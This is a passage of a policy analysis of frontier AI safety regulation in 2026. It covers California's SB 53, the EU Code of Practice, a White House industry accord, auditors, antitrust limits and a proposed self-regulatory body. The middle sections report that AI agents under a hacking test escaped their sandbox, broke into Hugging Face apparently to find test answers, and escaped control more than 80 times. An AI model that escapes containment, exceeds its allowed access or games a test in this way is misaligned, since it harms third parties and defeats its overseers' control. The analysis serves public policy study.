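Employees may be the most likely to report a breach. SB 53 protects those responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to the public, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague who can act on it. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. These rules raise p in the compliance condition.

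The penalty, F, is much weaker. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation depending on its severity. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. Even the smallest company in the large-developer category, with $500 million of annual revenue, takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the largest fine for one violation. If waiting for a safeguard would cost a company $20 million, it could choose not to wait, pay the maximum fine, and still be $19 million better off. Repeated violations or the embarrassment of a lawsuit might change that calculation.

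### New York, Illinois and Europe

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and the ability to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. CSIS observes that the most demanding state bills failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026. Both require developers to publish safety frameworks but differ from SB 53 in important details.

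| | Outside evaluation | Deadline for reporting an incident | Protection for whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | Optional, but the developer must disclose how far it used outsiders | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes |
| **New York** | Optional, with similar disclosure | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Removed before the final text |
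| **Illinois** | Required | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes |
| **EU Code of Practice** | Required, with exceptions | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes, mainly through a separate EU law |

The Illinois requirement may have effects well beyond the state. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, because California, New York and Illinois are too large to ignore. An outside evaluation for Illinois would presumably examine the same model that the company sells in other states.

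The European Union starts from a statute rather than the companies' promises. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks, but it says little about how. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with input from companies and others, fills in the details. Companies that voluntarily sign the Code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't sign have to persuade the European Commission that their own methods are good enough.

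Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the code by the time these duties took effect in August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. One disputed provision requires outside evaluation unless a model is similar to one already known to be safe or the signatory can't find qualified evaluators. Companies said this requirement went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the working group on reducing technical risks, replied that they should not "grade their own homework".

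Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce these duties from 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, order a company to withdraw the model, and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A signatory can't rewrite the Code by itself, but it has a good deal of freedom in writing its own framework under the Code.

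### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in its *Preparedness Framework* (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

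The framework called for safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but called the wording "ambiguous". In a safety report published with the model, OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in its tests and that its internal experts agreed.

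OpenAI used those tests as proxies because it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out such autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks without help. It added that if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed the wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity in them.

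The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. When it sued OpenAI in November, its announcement concerned other events and did not mention the GPT-5.3-Codex release. The announcement therefore did not clarify for the public what the framework required, or for other developers how clearly they need to write theirs.

OpenAI's reading may have been sincere. But if the clarification in the safety report changed the framework, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the amended text and a justification within 30 days, whereas OpenAI did not have to publish anything more if the clarification only explained what the framework had always meant. A developer accused of breaking its framework will therefore prefer to say that it is explaining the text rather than changing it.

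### Why vague promises are safer

Suppose two developers each release a model with dangerous hacking skills, and neither adds a particular monitoring system first. Developer A's framework said it would install this system before releasing any model that passed a stated test, while Developer B's said it would apply safeguards appropriate to the risk. The public faces the same danger from both models, but only A has clearly broken its framework. B can argue that its existing safeguards were appropriate, and the state would have to show that no fair reading of the promise supports that argument.

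A's lawyers will probably advise it to write more like B next time. ISDA warned in 2018 that firms would respond to official recognition of their codes by writing "defensive codes", and SB 53 gives AI developers a stronger reason to write defensively because a breach can lead directly to a fine.

Swap contracts have less of this problem. A dealer may owe money at one time and be owed it at another, so it wants terms that a court can apply to either side. A safety framework has no counterparty, and precise wording mostly creates liabilities for the developer that wrote it.

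A vague framework also helps a company under SB 53's rule against misleading statements. The rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and more statements about a framework are reasonable when the framework is unclear. The exemption does not cover a failure to comply with the framework itself, so a clear promise remains enforceable even if the company broke it by honest mistake.

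Some pressures discourage vague frameworks. A framework must address thresholds and safeguards, and critics would notice if a company replaced numbers with generalities. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. SB 53 doesn't require courts to read frameworks this way, but legislators could add such a rule without deciding which safeguards are best.

### The Hugging Face break-in

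In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, and had turned off the filters that normally prevent them from attacking other systems. The models escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have been looking for answers to the test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), citing the state's later complaint, reports that about 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents reached five customer datasets.

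OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, but SB 53 probably didn't require it to. Under the law, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines four kinds of incident.

| Kind of incident | Did the break-in fit? |
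|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that causes death or injury | No, because there were no reported injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass | No, because the known damage was far too small |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but there were no reported injuries |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

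The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to the fourth kind of incident, and only when the evaluation was designed to make a model deceive its developer. That is a little narrower than KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to test hacking, so a lawyer could argue that OpenAI had to report the escape, but would still need to show that the models had deceived OpenAI and that catastrophic risk had materially increased. The developer is also the first to decide whether an incident qualifies.

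Legislators had created much of this gap. According to the California Assembly's analysis, amendments to the bill limited some categories of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm. Companies therefore don't have to report every failed test, but the state may not learn of a loss of control until somebody is hurt.

The duty to follow a framework was not much more useful. Frameworks must cover the risk that a model will get around oversight during internal use, so a broken promise about containment might have supported a case. But that duty concerns risks on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, so it is poorly suited to a lawsuit over five datasets.

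### California turns to older laws

In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation. On 24 September he joined a bipartisan group of 25 attorneys general who asked Congress for mandatory federal oversight of safety testing and incident investigators with direct access to companies' records. A coalition of 15 states also demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

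California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued it on 16 November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws instead of SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is public nuisance law, which covers conduct that interferes with rights shared by a community, such as public safety.

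The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies and missed signs that agents had already escaped. It says OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents.

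These are allegations. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson said that the lawsuit singled out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since July. The claim that the problem is shared has some support, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, but escapes at other companies would not make OpenAI's statements about its own controls true.

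The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender the profits from them. It also wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted 80 incidents once against each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000. It could be much larger if the court counted a separate violation for each person a misleading statement reached. For a company of OpenAI's size, having to change its practices and surrender profits is probably a greater threat than the penalties.

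The FSA took a similar approach when it fined Barclays over LIBOR under its general principles. General laws are harder to evade by careful drafting, because a court can ask whether a company was careless or misleading even if its framework promised little. They are also less predictable, and they usually apply after the damage has occurred. A company might respond by saying less about its controls, though SB 53 limits how much a large developer can leave out.

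### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

OpenAI had asked for changes to SB 53 on 21 August, before the state opened its investigation. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to protect their systems throughout development. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, it was the first major AI developer to ask for changes to the law. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it.

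OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of a serious incident, covering conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. This definition fits the attack on Hugging Face but would not cover an attack confined to the developer's own systems. The state says in its complaint that OpenAI's agents also compromised the company's internal infrastructure. An internal attack could be just as dangerous if the agents disabled the tools for monitoring them.

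Some observers suspected a commercial motive. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the extra costs could protect established companies from newer rivals. OpenAI had made much the same argument against state rules in 2025, when it wrote that large firms could absorb compliance costs but young companies often could not. The objection would matter more if California extended SB 53's duties to smaller developers, since most of them now apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

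Another, less cynical explanation is that a developer loses ground to less careful rivals if it alone adopts demanding safeguards. OpenAI said its new safeguards had taken considerable engineering work and computing power, and had delayed its research. The Federal Reserve's rule on resolution stays had helped large dealers with a similar problem by forcing their competitors to offer the same terms. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web supported government intervention for this reason, asking, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?"

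### Evidence for later rules

The best argument for SB 53 is that nobody yet knows enough to write a good detailed rule. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that legislators who act early may lock in ineffective policies, while those who wait leave the public exposed. It proposes letting companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards, and requiring them to disclose evidence that public bodies can verify. Contributors to the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives incident reports, so they know the subject well but are not all disinterested.

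Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* similarly argues that future policy will need the information that disclosure provides, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The history of AI testing gives these arguments some support. If a statute had fixed the biological tests of 2023 as the requirement, developers would now have to run tests that most of their models pass and that no longer reveal much about the danger.

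So far, however, the law has produced little evidence that the public can use. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until January 2027. The public learned about the Hugging Face attack from the victim and from OpenAI's announcement, and an investigation revealed the larger number of escapes. SB 53 also gives no agency a specific power to test a model, so it is weaker on the "verify" half of the Carnegie report's title.

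Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that managing catastrophic risk requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, while SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) recommends that a federal law let agencies set binding standards that draw on companies' best existing practices. It also argues that SB 53 lacks "updateability" as a model for federal law, though it notes that California's active legislature passes hundreds of bills a year. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes each year from 2027, but legislators would still have to pass them.

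Companies can also lower the standard the law holds them to. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, summarised SB 53 as requiring a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it, while letting the company change the plan as needed. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, and did not prevent this. The law may not have caused the change, which Karnofsky had been urging for about a year. But it gives every developer a new reason to remove a demanding promise before it becomes a burden.

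A developer could also publish a modest framework for legal purposes and keep its more ambitious promises in a separate policy. The rule against misleading statements would still apply to anything the developer said about managing catastrophic risk, but the duty to comply might cover only the framework.

Flexibility is useful when a company replaces an obsolete test with a better one, but harder to defend when the company drops a safeguard because a model is ready before the safeguard is. SB 53 requires the company to justify either change publicly, but doesn't require anyone to judge whether the justification is good.

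### California's November proposals

On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including outside evaluators, independent checks of companies' frameworks and a way to shut models down (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). He had vetoed a shutdown requirement two years earlier. The agencies' recommendations appeared on 18 November, two days after Bonta's lawsuit.

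The proposals in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would replace the central feature of SB 53 by having the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incident and would need verified procedures for shutting down their models. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown. The state could also cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors without human input.

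Under such a baseline, a company could not remove a duty by deleting a sentence from its framework. The wider incident reports could also cover escapes like the one in July, before anyone is injured. But the state would have to decide what counts as safe enough, which SB 53 did not require. If officials chose poor tests, every developer would have to run them. A baseline might work better if companies could still add their own methods and the state could update it without a new statute.

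These are recommendations, and Newsom is about to leave office. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to act in January and said that companies "do not get to grade their own safety", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Federal opposition could still block a new law. President Trump created a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Newsom has asked Congress and Trump to adopt California's framework or use it as "a floor, not a ceiling".

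## Joint pledges, auditors and self-regulatory bodies for AI, 2026

In September 2026, while Trump was still resisting new rules for AI, the heads of two leading developers urged the industry to slow down. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was the most outspoken. Sam Altman of OpenAI also wanted developers to "pace the frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *AI's biggest players promise to police themselves at the White House*). Models at several companies had recently escaped from their tests, most seriously in the Hugging Face break-in, which made the warnings harder to dismiss than they would have been a year earlier.

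A company can slow down on its own. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September. The next day Altman said in a television interview that OpenAI was "pacing our progress", which sometimes meant not training a model at all. But a developer that slows down alone may lose customers to those that don't, which is the collective action problem Anthropic cited when it dropped its pause commitment. A joint slowdown would remove that disadvantage, provided each company could check that the others were complying.

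By contrast, Nolan describes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips many developers use to train their models, as firmly against regulation and aligned with Trump. Trump argued that the United States could not risk slowing down while China raced ahead.

### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September Trump invited technology executives to lunch at the White House, and six of them signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with him. They were Amodei, Huang, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The text fills one page. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of it, including the "four layers of controls and audits" that each company has to set up:

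1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
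4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company deals with what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). None of the four layers requires a company to slow down or to stop at a specified capability.

The accord's origins may explain this. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that the idea came from a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that he then drafted the text, and Nolan adds that Huang helped to gather support for it. So two of the executives least interested in a slowdown shaped the industry's response to calls for one. Amodei signed, but said afterwards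 that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch but did not sign. Both were among the first seven companies to make voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way* (2023).

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A company that ignores it still takes some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against firms that mislead consumers about safety, and a signed public promise could be evidence of what consumers were led to expect. The day after the lunch, the FTC disclosed a broad safety investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic.

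Signing required little new from some of the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to outside auditors, so for them the third layer repeated an existing promise. It may have been a larger step for the others. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute found the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but one that left questions unanswered (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Zuckerberg called it a start. The text allows for the four layers to become law later, so even people who think it too weak could try to build on it.

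### Auditors by 31 December

The accord set no deadlines, but Trump's AI task force agreed some with the six companies when they met on 3 December. The task force had formally adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main American regulator of financial markets, from 2017 to 2020. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines.

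| What each company has to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have a board committee of independent directors meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

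The companies are only "aiming" to hold the board meeting, according to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Auditors have no date by which they must finish any work, and missing a deadline carries no penalty. By contrast, when the Federal Reserve set deadlines for the stay on derivatives contracts, a client that missed them could no longer make new trades with the covered banks.

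Each company will pick its own auditor and presumably pay the bill. Companies listed on American stock exchanges also pay their financial auditors, but Congress added protections in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Independent directors must choose the auditor and set the fee, there are many other services the auditor can't sell to the same client, and a public board inspects the larger audit firms. The accord calls for independent directors to receive the AI auditor's reports but doesn't specify who hires the auditor. Because only six companies are in the accord, an auditor that loses one as a client may have trouble replacing it, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

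A deeper problem is that an auditor may confirm that a company follows its own procedures without assessing whether they are adequate. If a company decides to review one in every hundred of its AI agents' sessions for signs of hacking, an auditor could confirm that it does so and report that the control is operating as intended, although a single dangerous session would have a 99% chance of escaping review. Certification under Responsible Care may have failed for a similar reason.

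An auditor needs a standard that the company did not choose for itself. The standards due in January are "internal", so each company can apparently write its own. Nolan reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an industry body to set shared safety standards and hope to launch it by early 2027, after an earlier attempt by OpenAI and Anthropic stalled. If the dates hold, the companies will have hired their auditors before there is an agreed standard to audit them against.

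Auditors' access matters as much, and the accord would accept either a short check of one model or months inside a company's confidential records. METR has already seen Anthropic remove much of the evidence from one of its public assessments. Still, auditors with inside access to several developers might eventually make a joint slowdown more practical. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on evidence about what its competitors have built and how well they have protected it, and Anthropic currently has to guess at both.

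### When slowing down together is illegal

Competitors who meet to write standards also have to be careful what they agree to, because the Sherman Act of 1890, the foundation of American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies may lawfully slow down at the same time if each decides for itself, even if each hopes the others will do the same, but an agreement to slow down could break the law.

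Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without considering whether they do any good. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A pact between three developers to release no stronger models for six months would look a lot like an agreement to limit output. Customers would keep paying for the older models, and none of the three would face a better product from the other two.

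A safety motive might not protect the pact from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers said that cheap bids led to careless work and unsafe buildings. The court rejected any defence based on the idea that competition itself was unreasonable. Developers who say that racing one another makes them careless would be making much the same argument. They could add that a dangerous model harms people who never bought it, but this might not distinguish their case, since an unsafe bridge does too.

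The courts have good reason to be suspicious. In the 1960s the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls, and they settled in 1969. An agreement to hold back can also delay safety improvements, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether it does.

The table gives a rough idea of the risk under American law. The details of a real agreement could change the answer.

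| What the developers do | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Each slows down on its own | Lawful |
| They share security flaws or testing methods | Usually lawful, if they keep prices and release plans out of it |
| They agree on a common safety test | Courts weigh the effects, and look harder if the test shuts out a smaller rival |
| They agree not to train or release models for a time | High risk, perhaps without any weighing of benefits |
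| They ask the government to slow everyone down | Protected, even if they would profit |

Support from the White House does not make an agreement legal. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had jointly propped up petrol prices, and held that tacit approval from federal officials gave them no immunity. A federal case over the accord's meetings seems unlikely, because the FTC helps enforce antitrust law and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice-chair of the AI task force. But states and injured customers can also sue, and a customer who wins collects three times the loss.

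Companies can reduce the antitrust risk in several ways. They can ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a plan, though a favourable reply doesn't stop anyone else from suing. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The Act might cover some work on AI security, but a long halt to training would be harder to justify under a law that Congress wrote mainly to increase production. A new statute would give the surest protection, and one proposal borrows from the regulation of stockbrokers.

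### A regulator run by the developers

A self-regulatory organisation is an industry body that makes and enforces binding rules for its members, usually under a public supervisor. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for American brokerage firms under SEC supervision. In April 2026 a Harvard law student proposed a version for AI in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, published on the legal site Lawfare (Thomas 2026).

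| | FINRA | Thomas's AI body |
|---|---|---|
| **Members** | More than 3,000 brokerage firms | Perhaps a dozen developers |
| **Who must join** | Every brokerage firm that trades securities | Every developer above a set size, measured for example by computing power, revenue or research spending |
| **Public supervisor** | The SEC | A new federal agency |
| **Funding** | Fees from the industry, for a budget of $1.3 billion | Fees from developers |
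| **Severest penalty** | A permanent bar from the business | A bar from operating, in extreme cases |

Thomas would give the job to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that in April included every major American developer except xAI. The forum is already gaining a role under the accord, since the companies will now communicate with the task force through it, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Congress would have to make membership compulsory, give the forum's rules legal force and empower an agency to overrule it.

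The body's rules could require a minimum period of testing, outside audits or a set share of revenue for safety work. Developers' staff could help write them, and because fees would fund the body, it could pay salaries that a government agency can't. Thomas wants to copy FINRA's two procedures for changing rules. Minor changes take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Major ones first need public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. An AI body could therefore replace an outdated biology test within days. The overseeing agency would keep final authority partly because American courts apply constitutional limits to how much public power Congress can give a private group.

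FINRA also examines its members' operations, investigates suspected breaches, and can fine, suspend or expel members. A member can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In Thomas's example, a developer whose model scores above a threshold on a test for biological risk must run further safety tests before releasing it. If the developer releases the model without finishing those tests, the body can suspend the model and fine the developer. The agency could go to court if the body did nothing.

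Compulsory membership makes expulsion a serious threat. Unlike a member of an ordinary trade body, a brokerage firm can't escape a heavy fine by resigning, because it would then have to stop trading securities. It also solves much of the collective action problem, because a developer that finishes its tests knows its American rivals have to do the same. And a statute could exempt the body's supervised rules from antitrust law.

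The body may be unwilling to expel a member. If FINRA bars one of its 3,000 brokerage firms, the firm's clients will find another. If an AI body barred one of a dozen developers, it could cut off millions of users and perhaps parts of the government, so suspending a single model is probably the strongest penalty it would use. Thomas accepts that strong independent directors would be needed to counterbalance a small membership of very influential companies, but also wants every member to have a seat on the board. With twelve members, the board would need thirteen independent directors to outvote them.

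Thomas also goes too far in claiming that no developer would be at a disadvantage for investing in safety. American rules might apply to a Chinese company that sold its models in the United States, but they would not slow its research in China. Trump makes this objection to any slowdown, and an industry body would not resolve it.

### The missing odd eighths

FINRA's history is a harder test of the idea. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), both regulated brokerage firms and owned the NASDAQ stock market. Dealers on NASDAQ quoted one price to buy a share and a higher price to sell it, and earned the difference, known as the spread.

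In 1991, share prices moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), by the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz, examined 1991 quotes for 100 heavily traded NASDAQ stocks. For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never used an odd eighth, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. Similar stocks on the New York and American exchanges, where trading worked differently, traded at the full range of eighths.

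If dealers quote prices only in even eighths of a dollar, the smallest possible spread is 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares at $20.25 and immediately sold them at $20 would lose $250. With a spread of one eighth, the loss would be $125.

Any dealer could have won business by quoting an odd eighth, so it is surprising that hardly any did. Christie and Schultz could not explain this by trading volume or the other usual influences on spreads, and asked whether the dealers were tacitly colluding, though they had no direct evidence of an agreement. The change that followed newspaper reports of their findings in May 1994 is hard to explain innocently. Dealers in several of the largest stocks, including Microsoft and Intel, suddenly began to use odd eighths, and a follow-up study found that spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half.

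By the compliance condition alone, this private code was very effective. Every dealer could see every other dealer's quotes at once, so a breach was almost certain to be detected. The firms could police one another well when the rule made them money. The SEC later found that dealers had harassed colleagues who narrowed the spread and had sometimes refused to trade with them.

On 8 August 1996 the SEC found that the NASD had failed to oversee the NASDAQ market properly and that dealers had undue influence over how it regulated them. The SEC's order imposed fourteen undertakings, including independent public representation in the NASD's governance, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The dealers also faced antitrust claims, because the exemption for supervised rules did not cover a convention the SEC had never approved. They eventually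 paid investors about $1 billion to settle.

Two academics used published prices to find what the industry's regulator had missed or ignored. Outsiders have no comparable data on AI developers, because test results, near misses and records of what agents did inside a company mostly stay private. An AI body that kept them private would be asking the public to trust it as investors had trusted the NASD. Thomas expects a dozen companies to be easier to watch than thousands of brokers, among whom Bernie Madoff's fraud went unnoticed for years. That should help the supervising agency, but outside researchers would still need data.

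### FINRA asks for its board back

The NASD sold NASDAQ in 2006 and became FINRA a year later, when it merged with part of the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm. Public members still outnumber industry members on its board, but on 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let it reverse that balance.

FINRA's board now has between 16 and 25 members. Under the proposal it would have between 13 and 20, and industry members would outnumber public ones by one or two. A 13-member board could have seven members from the industry, five from the public and FINRA's chief executive. Bureaucracy Times reports that the industry could also have majorities on the nominating and regulatory policy committees, while the audit committee would keep its public majority. FINRA has to apply separately for relief from the 1996 order.

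FINRA wants more industry expertise on its board. It says that selling NASDAQ removed conflicts that had led to the order, that professional staff now decide on enforcement, and that people outside the member firms judge the cases. These are reasonable points, and the SEC would still have to approve major rules. But a board can influence enforcement without taking part in any case, by choosing the people in charge and the rules they enforce.

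The request is awkward for Thomas, who had cited FINRA's independent majority as an example of the SEC's oversight six months earlier. It doesn't defeat the proposal, because the SEC can refuse the request. But it suggests writing the independent majority into the statute, so that the industry would have to persuade Congress to remove it. An AI body also couldn't use FINRA's main argument, that it could remove a conflict of interest by selling a stock market, because AI developers would always be writing rules for products they sell.

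### Liability instead

Some critics think it is a mistake to start from self-regulation. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubts that the leading companies' intentions match the public interest closely enough to justify how much Trump trusts them, Rugaber and colleagues report. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that the only way to reduce the harm was through "robust legal liability", regulation and a change in the race between developers.

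One advantage of liability is that victims can sue without waiting for a regulator. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in under a California computer fraud law, according to Duball. Damages may work well for harm of that size, because the company can pay them and will want to avoid paying again.

Thomas objects that liability fails for the largest disasters. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion causes $5 trillion of damage. It can lose at most $1 trillion, so the other $4 trillion does not affect its decisions, however strict the law is. Compulsory insurance would not cover much of the difference. Even as a pool, private insurers offer American nuclear plants policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner. Courts also act after the event, which is too late if the harm can't be undone.

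That argument supports adding rules to liability, which Pascal also wants. The two mainly disagree about whether developers should help write those rules. Either version needs Congress, and Thomas thinks a deal is possible because the industry wants a federal law that overrides state laws and safety advocates want binding rules. On the day of the accord, though, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that consensus on AI legislation had been "elusive" and that advances in the technology had made an earlier House report on the subject obsolete.
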